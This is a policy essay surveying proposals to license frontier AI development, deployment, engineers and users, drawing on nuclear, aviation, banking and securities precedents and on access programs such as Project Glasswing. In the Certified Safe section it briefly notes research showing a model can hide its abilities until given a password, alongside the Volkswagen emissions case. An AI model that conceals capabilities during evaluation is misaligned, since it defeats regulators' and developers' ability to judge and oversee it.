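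Since then, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI had placed its forthcoming Astra model at its "critical" level for cyber capability, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI says this level calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The classification makes the danger that the researchers wanted to prepare for much less hypothetical, though it doesn't prove that licensing is the right response.

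### Permission to deploy and permission to develop

A deployment license, as *Frontier AI Regulation* describes it, would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met a set of safety standards. The developer would have to keep meeting them to keep the license. The paper also sketches how the results of a risk assessment could decide the terms of release:

- If the assessment finds severe harm extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
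- If it finds no severe risk but leaves real uncertainty, the developer limits who can obtain the weights and watches the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer may have to check customers' identities or limit the model to beneficial applications.
- If it finds severe risks that the developer can't reliably reduce, the model stays locked away, and the developer considers deleting it.

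A development license would apply earlier. One reason to require one is that thieves can steal a model, or staff can leak it, before release. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A development license would also cover models that a developer uses only in-house, for instance to invent other products.

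Governments require permission to develop a product less often than permission to sell it, but they do in some fields. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and it must fly under special restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins have to register with the government, undergo a security assessment and allow inspections. In both cases the research itself can hurt people, and supporters of development licenses say the same about frontier AI.

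A development license might require developers to protect against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess risks before each new training run. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that such rules could slow research on making AI reliable, and so worsen the problem they are meant to solve. It suggests subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* combines the two permissions. It proposes a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy, with power to approve individual models. Any company planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) would have to apply. No known model had passed that threshold when the proposal appeared in 2024. The company would report its planned total while still designing the model. The regulator could also require an application for a somewhat smaller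 project if the design is unusual.

For most projects above the threshold, a board of independent experts and senior inspectors takes over. The company can't begin training until the board accepts its application. The application has to include the model's details, a timetable, proof of security and where the company plans to deploy the model. It also has to forecast the model's performance at set points during training, with a margin of error, and describe safety measures that would still be strong enough if the model turned out somewhat more capable than expected.

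The forecasts help the board tell whether the company understands what it is building. A company that forecasts too high has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that forecasts too low risks an interruption. The company tests saved copies of the model during training, and if the results fall outside the margin, it has to revise its remaining forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can stop the run in extreme cases, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and seems likely to improve much further.

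The regulator writes the requirements for release while the model trains. They are meant to be as precise as aircraft rules, one of which requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Aircraft with unusual features must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Similarly, if an AI model proved able to browse the internet unaided, its developer might have to show that it follows websites' limits on automated visitors.

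After training, the company runs its tests in ways meant to bring out the model's worst behavior. The regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones, and can add its own private tests. If the model meets every requirement, the company may deploy it, but only on the approved terms.

If a requirement isn't met, the board can ask for more evidence, or the company can alter the model, in which case it has to repeat a large share of the tests. The company can also ask to deploy the same model in a narrower setting where the requirement doesn't apply. If none of this works, the company is not allowed to deploy the model. Approval doesn't need regular renewal, but the company and the regulator test the model again as new techniques make it more capable. The regulator also inspects the company and collects reports of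 accidents and near misses. It can fine the company or suspend or revoke the approval.

*Certified Safe* describes problems that could defeat the scheme. Researchers don't yet know how to write a complete list of requirements for a general-purpose model, or how to test each one reliably. A company could also show the regulator one model and deploy another. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have also shown that a model can hide its abilities until someone enters a password.

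The falling cost of training also makes the threshold hard to set. By one projection, a capability level that cost more than $150 million to reach in 2024 would cost about $1 million by 2028. The regulator could then lower the threshold and face far more applicants, or raise it and miss dangerous models.

### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, wants licenses for more of the industry. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes an independent US agency led by commissioners from both parties, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The agency would issue three kinds of license.

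| License | Who needs it | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer that plans to use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model | A detailed plan for managing the risks of development and deployment, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | A cloud provider or data center that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second | Tracking of its hardware, and checks on who its customers are |
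| Application | A developer that builds a product on a licensed model | A statement of the purposes and economic sectors the product is for |

The developer needs the training license before the run begins, and the application license before it builds a product. Approval is automatic for a product that closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capability. A board of experts within the agency could order the shutdown of dangerous models and applications already in use.

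ControlAI's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in *Certified Safe*. Its compute threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second is lower still in practice, because a data center running at that rate would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A leading AI chip of 2024 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a business with about a hundred of them would need a license. At the $30,000 per chip that *Certified Safe* gives, they would cost around $3 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, required only reports, and only on computing clusters a thousand times as powerful. ControlAI's low compute threshold would make it harder to hide a large training run by dividing it among small providers, but it would also require licenses for many businesses that aren't involved in frontier AI.

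ControlAI would make some activities illegal even with a license. It would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence at general tasks, and AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. The second ban would disrupt current practice at the leading AI companies. Dietterich similarly thinks that no organization should qualify in the case of police body cameras, but that view concerns one use of a program, while ControlAI would ban a whole class of systems.

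### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear plants already operate under a system about as strict as the one ControlAI wants. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it, much like separate licenses to develop and deploy an AI model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the company to show that it has the technical ability and, in general, the money to run the plant.

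Reactor operators need their own licenses, which require a written examination and an operating test for a particular plant. Before applying, a trainee must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that staff need stringent security clearances.

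Neither *Certified Safe* nor ControlAI includes a financial test in the evidence an applicant submits. A developer that runs short of money after approval might cut back on security or monitoring, and no test of the model would reveal that in advance. But a financial test would make entry harder for start-ups, and it would not show whether a rich company was careful.

Nuclear regulators also have an easier job in one respect. A reactor does one thing at one site, and engineers have a good idea of what a disaster there would look like. A regulator of general-purpose AI would have to anticipate dangers in every field where people might use it.

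### Company, model or use

A nuclear license covers a company at a particular site, whereas approval under *Certified Safe* covers a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think the law should not focus on models. They would apply frontier AI rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, for example $1 billion a year.

They first argue that computing thresholds are weak. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on many tasks when it had more time to work on an answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count computation used to generate artificial training data, or weeks of work lost when a run fails and has to restart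 from an earlier copy. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever accounting method kept them under the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might have a highly capable AI agent that lacks the knowledge to make biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it but can't act on it. Each might pass its own test, yet the two could be dangerous together. A spy on the staff might also steal a training method that would let a hostile country build a powerful model. Rules about the company's security and internal checks could address both problems, which inspecting one model at a time would miss.

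They compare AI to banking. A pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for regulators to approve the pill itself. But a safe financial product can become dangerous whenever the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system resembles the financial product, because its safety depends on what its developer does after release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address which companies the law should cover, but they don't call for a license or take a position on what those companies should have to do. They mention options ranging from disclosure to nuclear-style oversight. A license for those companies could be added to their framework, and it would avoid having to decide when daily retraining has produced a new model. Each company would report on its systems at regular intervals and before any decision likely to greatly increase capability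 or create a substantial risk of severe harm.

A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking and labor law. The bigger problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer to this.

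Regulating only the final use would avoid these problems, but *Certified Safe* objects that it would leave a newly trained model unprotected against theft and would not cover a developer's use of its own model. The two licensing schemes also differ here. In the power grid case, the board in *Certified Safe* would examine the AI company's model if it was large enough but would not regulate the utility's control room, while ControlAI would probably require all three applicants to get an application license.

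### Unlawful until justified

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would focus on how AI is used and shift the burden of proof to developers. High-risk AI would be unlawful unless its developer first showed that it was accurate and fair, that it didn't discriminate or manipulate people, and that it had a legitimate purpose and legal basis. At present, someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program may have to discover and prove the error. Under their proposal, the developer would have to show that the program met these requirements before employers could use it.

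This extends licensing well beyond catastrophes. A hiring program, for example, can treat thousands of people unfairly before a court hears the first complaint. But fairness is harder to settle in advance than whether an emergency light works for 10 minutes, because reasonable people disagree about what a fair hiring decision is.

The European Union's AI Act includes some elements of licensing. Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and safety components in electricity supply, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and many products that already need safety checks. A substantial modification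 requires a new assessment.

In most cases, then, a provider that has completed the paperwork properly doesn't have to wait for official approval. The assessment covers the system and the provider's quality management procedures, and a company with ten years of safe operation has to meet the same requirements as one founded last month. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold above which ControlAI would require a license.

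The Act, as passed in 2024, required most high-risk systems to comply by August 2, 2026, and AI in products such as medical devices to comply by August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

### Tests and plans instead of a record

None of these proposals requires a company to have operated AI safely for a minimum time. In *Certified Safe*, the board considers an applicant's maturity and experience when deciding how closely to supervise it, and a company can use its experience to support its forecasts. A newcomer with convincing evidence could still win approval. ControlAI asks companies for plans. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have required companies to report incidents after licensing, which would have built a record without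 requiring one at the start. Nuclear operators must practice before they qualify, but they can do so on a simulator.

The omission makes sense if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. Airlines get frequent warnings from engine shutdowns, which rarely kill anyone. There might be no such warning before someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, and years of harmless use would mostly show that nobody had seriously tried to misuse it.

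Tests can miss things, however, as the FAA acknowledged when it approved the 777. A licensing regulator, which already sets the conditions of deployment, could borrow from the earned-permission view by allowing a model to reach a few thousand users first and widening the permission as incident reports came in. That would help with faults that appear often and do little damage, but only testing could reveal the rarest and worst failures, and it might miss them.

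### Whether officials could judge the evidence

How well licensing works depends on the expertise of the officials who decide on licenses. According to *Certified Safe*, about 15% of Americans work in government, but only about 5% of those with doctorates in AI do. By comparison, the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. Officials who can't follow the evidence may rely on the companies they regulate to explain it.

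*Certified Safe* replies that the regulator would need relatively few experts, because only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models and each starts a new one only every year or two. The regulator could also hire academics for particular cases and use automated tests from trusted developers. It would see confidential results from every applicant, so after several cases it might know things about AI safety that no single company knew. This last reply is the most persuasive. The first depends on training staying expensive, but the same report projects that it will become cheaper.

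Money would help the regulator recruit staff, and ControlAI wants AI companies to provide it through fees, as drug and device makers help fund the FDA. In 2024, fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety. *Certified Safe* also supports fees but warns that they could make a regulator too friendly to the industry that pays it.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes asking less of the regulator at first. Lawmakers would begin with broad legal principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe and secure. Developers would work out how to comply, since they know the technology best, while regulators and outside reviewers monitored them closely. The government would urgently hire and train experts, and write more detailed rules as people learned which precautions worked.

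This assumes that officials with limited expertise are better at judging a company's precautions than at designing them. That is often true in other fields, where inspectors can recognize a bad fire exit without being architects. But Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce than specific rules and give companies less certainty. A developer can argue for months about whether a model is "safe and secure", but has little room to dispute whether it ran a required test. Officials would also need good judgment from the start, when they would have the least experience.

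The government would also struggle to keep its experts. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests a compulsory waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they oversaw. That would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but also make government jobs less attractive to experts who can already earn more at AI companies.

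## The view that engineers should be licensed and users vetted

Officials who license a company or a model have to judge technology they understand less well than the engineers who built it do. Some researchers would license those engineers, as states license doctors, and hold them responsible for what they build. Others would vet the users of the most dangerous models. Under either plan, a named person or organization could lose a license or access to the models.

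### Principles without penalties

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argued that this similarity was misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a legal duty to pursue it. A developer's main duty is to the company's shareholders, and the people a program harms may not be anyone's clients. Medicine also has centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor, some of it prompted by atrocities such as the Nazi experiments on human beings, which led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. It has ethics committees, professional boards and other tested ways of turning broad principles into rules for particular cases. A doctor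 who breaks the rules can face a malpractice suit and lose the right to practice.

Software has no equivalent of that last penalty. Two of the largest professional associations in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, can expel members who violate their codes of ethics, but expelled members can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software professionals and students. He also cites a review that found a code reduces unethical behavior only where an organization builds it into its culture and enforces it.

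He concluded that governments may need to license the developers of high-risk AI. They license many professions that serve the public, and he found it odd that they don't license the people who build systems to replace a professional's judgment. Licensing could start with systems that carry higher risk or serve the public sector, such as face recognition for the police.

A license would supply the penalty but not the shared aim, history or methods. Mittelstadt also gives reasons to doubt that the penalty would fall on the right person. Large teams, often spread across several countries, build AI systems. No member understands the whole system, and investigators can rarely trace a fault to one person or decision. He warns that focusing on unethical individuals leaves unethical companies with too little of the blame. His paper supports licensing engineers mainly if their employers are regulated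 too.

### An oath for AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, makes a fuller case in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. She begins with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict the course of the disease. One review examined 62 of them and found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals were already using some tools. The developers had made basic errors in training and testing, and some had designed, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks. Sharma blames engineers who did not know how to build something better, or whose employers told them not to.

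She wants a federal licensing board, which would first define who counts as an AI engineer. People who train models would count, but the board would have to decide whether people who compile the training data or test the models do too. It could later create several tiers of license. Applicants would complete a standard education that includes safety and ethics, then prove their competence. The board would set technical and ethical standards and investigate complaints. It could fine engineers who fall short, suspend them, or revoke their licenses.

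Sharma would model those standards on the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, which thousands of experts spent six years drafting, field-testing and opening to public criticism. AI engineers may not have that long. A manual begun when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would still be unfinished.

A license would also let someone injured by an AI product sue the engineer for malpractice, and no contract clause could remove the engineer's liability. The court would compare the engineer's conduct with what competent colleagues customarily do. Sharma likes this standard partly because it protects careful engineers from juries that don't understand the work. An engineer who followed a responsible minority opinion would not be guilty of malpractice. But the standard would also protect careless engineers in an industry where carelessness is customary, so the board's written standards would have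 to be stricter than common practice from the start.

To deal with large teams, Sharma borrows a rule from construction. In 1981 a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he wasn't managing, assuming the colleague in charge would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal goes on the final design is responsible for all of it. An AI product could also require a seal, and whoever gave it would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test. The rule would still work at a company where AI models write much of the code, because it makes the person who approves the product responsible.

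A licensed engineer could also refuse an order. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many people if patient care would suffer, because that would be malpractice. If the profession decided that publishing the weights of highly capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers publish them. The license would belong to the engineer, who could take it to a start-up and show it to investors. Sharma contrasts this with licensing companies or models, which she thinks would push talent toward the big firms.

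Her plan does least about the catastrophes that lead others to want licenses for frontier models. It leaves out academic research and open-source work because the people who do it aren't selling a product to the public. A volunteer who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model would therefore need no permission. Damages would not help either, because an engineer could pay for even less of the harm from a pandemic than an AI company could. The right to refuse might help a good deal, at least in a company that is rushing its safety tests to meet a launch date.

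Opponents of professional licensing, in AI and many other fields, say it keeps competitors out without improving the service. Sharma concedes that some licenses are hard to defend. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She would give half the seats on the board to people who don't practice AI engineering, and give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. She would also fund the board generously, because state medical boards have too few staff to monitor doctors properly.

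### The Texas license

Texas has already tried licensing people who write software. Since 1937, the state has required a license to use "engineer" as a professional title, and in June 1998 its engineering board added software engineering to its list of specialties. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that the board expected the change to improve programmers' education and work practices, but is itself skeptical. Other opponents predicted that companies would leave the state. A bill to halt the scheme failed in 1999, and in 2002 a member of the board's advisory committee on software wrote that he knew of no evidence of companies leaving.

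By May 2002, 44 people held the license, he reported in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* in Communications of the ACM. A waiver for experience made this possible. Texas had adopted it for engineers in every field, in response to the North American Free Trade Agreement, to make licensing easier for Canadian and Mexican engineers. Applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, could skip the usual exams, which covered engineering sciences that a software course might leave out, but they needed endorsements from a larger number of licensed engineers and went through closer scrutiny. Texas ended this experience threshold for software engineers in 2006, and from then on applicants had to pass an exam in some other branch of engineering.

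A national exam in software engineering began in 2013, and 81 people took it in its first five annual sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took the software exam for the first time in 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES, the council that runs the exams, dropped the software one after April 2019.

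The ACM had opposed the project almost from the beginning. Its council resolved in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. A year later it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. The association's magazine, Communications of the ACM, set out the reasons. A software engineer could be licensed only as a Professional Engineer, and all candidates were tested on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also take the license as an assurance that its holder could produce dependable software, and the ACM thought nobody yet knew enough about building software to give that assurance.

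The worry about false assurance is stronger for AI, because engineers often can't explain why a trained model behaves as it does. Sharma answers that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that standards can forbid the worst practices long before anyone agrees on the best ones. This is a fair answer as long as the public also understands that the license is a minimum standard.

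Too few people ever held the Texas license to show whether licensing makes software safer, but its history does show that programmers won't take a hard exam they don't need. Tim Miller, the director of exam services at NCEES, said that it was tough to get people to take the exam when state boards weren't regulating the profession. In practice, the license worked much like a certificate, since companies went on hiring programmers who had never heard of it.

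### The people behind trading algorithms

American financial regulators had more success with a much smaller group of programmers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory body that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since January 30, 2017, under *Regulatory Notice 16-21*, FINRA has required anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares to pass the Series 57 exam and register as a securities trader. Anyone who supervises that work day to day also needs this registration, which is in effect a license.

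The rule doesn't require most programmers to register. If a head trader decides how an algorithm should trade and a lead developer runs the team that writes it, both have to register, while the junior developers don't. FINRA wants each firm to have at least one person who understands both the strategy and the code well enough to tell whether the product will comply with the law.

FINRA also had to decide what counts as a new algorithm, a problem AI regulators face with models that change every day. It considers a modification significant if it affects the logic of the trading strategy. Switching data suppliers generally isn't significant, but changing the strategy's benchmark index is. A program that only suggests investments is exempt until someone enables it to place orders.

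A firm can't avoid the rule by buying its algorithm. The outside designers don't have to register, but the employee who monitors the algorithm must be a registered trader, and the firm is responsible for whatever the algorithm does. Hospitals and utilities mostly buy their AI too, so a similar rule for them would put the duty on someone the regulator has authority over.

Several things made this easier than licensing a whole occupation. Brokerage firms already had to register their traders with FINRA, so the exam and the inspectors were in place before programmers had to register, and no firm could ignore the requirement the way employers in Texas had. FINRA also gained the power to discipline the individuals behind an algorithm that breaks the rules, according to National Law Review. Few people had any reason to oppose the plan, and the SEC received only one letter about it, in support.

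The exam also had settled content. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2016), developers have to know as much about securities rules as traditional traders do. They don't have to prove that they can write reliable software, so FINRA never had to answer the question that the ACM had been unable to answer. The SEC expected better-educated developers to cause fewer problems, such as algorithms that fail to check orders or that flood the market with messages, but its order gives no figures to support this. The case therefore shows that licensing a few key programmers is workable, but not whether it makes markets safer.

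A regulator could use the same method in any industry that adopts AI and already has inspectors and a rulebook. It could test the person who approves changes to a diagnostic program on the medical device rules, or the person in charge of a switching program on the grid rules. The leading AI companies are few enough for a similar scheme, but there are not yet many rules on which to test their engineers.

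### Qualifying the user

Licensing engineers does not prevent other people from misusing what they build. Advocates of an "AI driver's license" would therefore require people to take a course in safe and ethical use and pass an exam before using an advanced AI system. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organizations would issue the licenses, and governments would audit the process and punish violations. AI companies would have to check that each customer had a license. The advocates estimate that getting one would take five to twelve hours of study, perhaps online. The license would be permanent and cover every advanced system.

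A course like that might help careless users, but it would hardly slow down malicious ones. The advocates say the license should reduce malicious use, among other dangers, but they would leave out background checks for now to keep it quick and cheap, and a criminal could still pass the ethics exam. The definition they suggest for an advanced system, the EU's high-risk category, is also a poor fit. It includes hiring software, so a manager who screens job applications with it would need a license, while someone using a general-purpose model to break into computers might not.

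An essay in Time takes the American armed forces as its model. They entrust very dangerous equipment to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30. Service members qualify for each task through courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations, which become more demanding as the equipment becomes more complicated or more lethal. Units must qualify too. For example, an aircraft carrier's crew and pilots must demonstrate together that they can operate safely. Even qualified people need permission for the gravest decisions. An officer with authority to release weapons must still ask the ship's captain before launching certain types.

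For AI, this would require an organization running a system in a critical role to qualify as a whole, much as Dietterich wants the people and the AI to be reliable together. People who use AI to design biological agents might need a personal number, like the one on a driver's license, so that courts and the police could trace misuse. The essay acknowledges that such a regime would create paperwork, shut some people out and perhaps differ between jurisdictions, and that qualifications may complicate a determined attacker's plans without preventing them. Armed forces have an advantage because they own the weapons and can lock them in an armory when nobody qualified is around.

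### Use without possession

An AI company can have a similar advantage if it keeps the model on its own computers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes letting users send requests to a model through a website or programming interface without ever receiving its weights. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

Structured access relies on two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, and for what. A company that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could try to remove medical text from the training data, or simply turn away customers who plan to use it that way. Modification controls stop users from getting around these limits by retraining the model or copying it. They are much easier to enforce when the user has no copy to alter, although a determined customer might still train an imitation on the model's answers.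 Companies can make that harder by capping the number of requests.

Shevlane's main argument is that withholding information is a clumsy way to control a tool. The owner of a medical record can disclose some facts and keep others private, but anyone who knows enough to run a piece of software can use it for any purpose, and anyone who knows less can't run it at all. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT, they withheld the final piece of code it needed to produce text because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't generate any replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

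A company that offers the model as a service can be more selective. OpenAI let customers use its GPT-3 models for harmless jobs such as extracting keywords, barred them from using the models for spam, and considered sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A company can also monitor what customers do, block those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't do any of this once it has published the weights.

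Critics object that structured access gives AI companies too much power, including over who may buy from them. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments already do for shops that sell alcohol. He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power evenly, since handcuffs mostly help the police no matter how many people own them, and an employee who downloads workplace surveillance software can't use it on the boss. These are good reasons not to treat publication as the democratic choice, but they don't make the companies accountable, and the companies alone set the rules until a government does.

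### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worried the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

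Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. On June 2 it announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organizations in power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026) put the new total at around 200 and reported that the Financial Times had named Samsung and NATO among the new members.

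According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimates that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. The published criteria favor organizations with the most to protect and don't include a record of using AI safely.

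By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, so access was clearly useful to them. Whether the vetting worked depends on whether any member misused the model or let it leak, and on how long attackers had to wait for a comparable model. There is some evidence on the second point. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged from public evidence that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards.

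The restriction therefore gave defenders several months, which helps only if they use the time to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic reported that its partners could now find flaws faster than they could confirm them, tell the software's maintainers and get fixes to users.

Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this powerful. Its 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. To reach the rest, the company turned from checking customers to restricting the model. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, it had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that had. The US government soon used an export-control directive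 to suspend access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, but later allowed access again.

Anthropic has kept the two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit it in risky areas. Ordinary customers don't seem to lose much. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Security teams and life scientists who need the restricted abilities can apply for Mythos through separate verification programs.

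Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. But some customers in the security program already had agreements under which it keeps nothing, and those agreements can continue until Anthropic finishes a monitor that runs on the customers' own systems. Until then, Anthropic has no record to examine for some of the people with access to the most dangerous version.

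OpenAI runs a similar program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which customers verify their identity to get fewer refusals on sensitive tasks. It also has a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. None of these programs is a license, so an organization that Anthropic turns down can legally get the same help from another company. If a rival sells a comparable model to everyone, the vetting no longer limits who can get that help.

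### Approved users who cause harm

The American registration system for dangerous germs and toxins, the Federal Select Agent Program, is a much older form of vetted access. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together, and approvals last at most three years. The FBI checks whether each person who will have access is disqualified by law, for example because of a serious criminal conviction.

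Checks of this kind keep out strangers with criminal records but are less useful against trusted insiders and honest mistakes. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory scientist who worked with anthrax, although he died before prosecutors could charge him. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, but in 2015 the Defense Department discovered that another army laboratory, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had for years been sending out live anthrax that staff believed was dead. An AI company that vets a bank or a power company is likewise trusting every employee of that customer who gets a login.

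Spyware resembles AI more closely, and its history is worse. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone and read its messages. NSO needs a license from Israel's defense ministry to export it, and says it sells only to government agencies, for use against crime and terrorism. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to use Pegasus on Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. Researchers later found traces of it on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in several countries. The US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, saying foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists and others.

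All of those governments could have passed an identity check, because they had told NSO and the ministry truthfully that they were state agencies. The abuse was in whom they later chose to target. NSO said that it did not operate the spyware for its customers or see whom they were watching. It could investigate a complaint and cut a customer off, but only after the customer had read the messages.

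A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is better placed because it can see customers' requests as they make them. Monitoring those requests is therefore at least as important as vetting customers before giving them access, and the main concern is customers whose requests leave no record. Even a full record can be ambiguous, because someone who plans to repair a flaw may begin with the same request as someone who plans to exploit it.

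For the power grid, this view would require a named engineer who had passed an exam to be responsible for each of the three AI systems. The utility could use the AI company's model as a vetted customer, but vetting would not affect the start-up, which already has its own copy of a model.

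## The view that AI should not be licensed

Most opponents of licensing agree that AI can do serious harm, but they don't think a government permit is a good way to prevent it. They would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause, regulate particular uses of AI, let private bodies oversee developers, or require developers to publish what they know about the dangers.

Opponents of licensing make four arguments that people often conflate: officials can't sensibly test a product that has no fixed purpose; a license gives power to the companies that hold it; licensing keeps outsiders from studying and fixing AI systems; and the danger depends more on what people do with a model than on who made it. The best-known versions of these arguments date from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker, so it matters whether their proponents have changed their minds.

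### A product with no fixed purpose

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) asked whether the US government could carry out four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found problems with all four, and some of the worst were with licensing. A car regulator can design a useful crash test because it knows how cars crash, but an official would have to approve a general-purpose model before anyone has a full list of its uses.

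The FDA already deals with simpler versions of this problem and of the question of when an updated product needs a new license. It approved its first medical device with AI in 1995, and by August 2024 it had approved 950. It has begun to explore plans under which the first approval would also cover certain later updates, but not use in a different setting or group of patients. The FDA's experience suggests that governments can license AI that does one job. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), conclude that this kind of approval would suit frontier models badly if a government applied it "simplistically", so a more carefully adapted version might still work.

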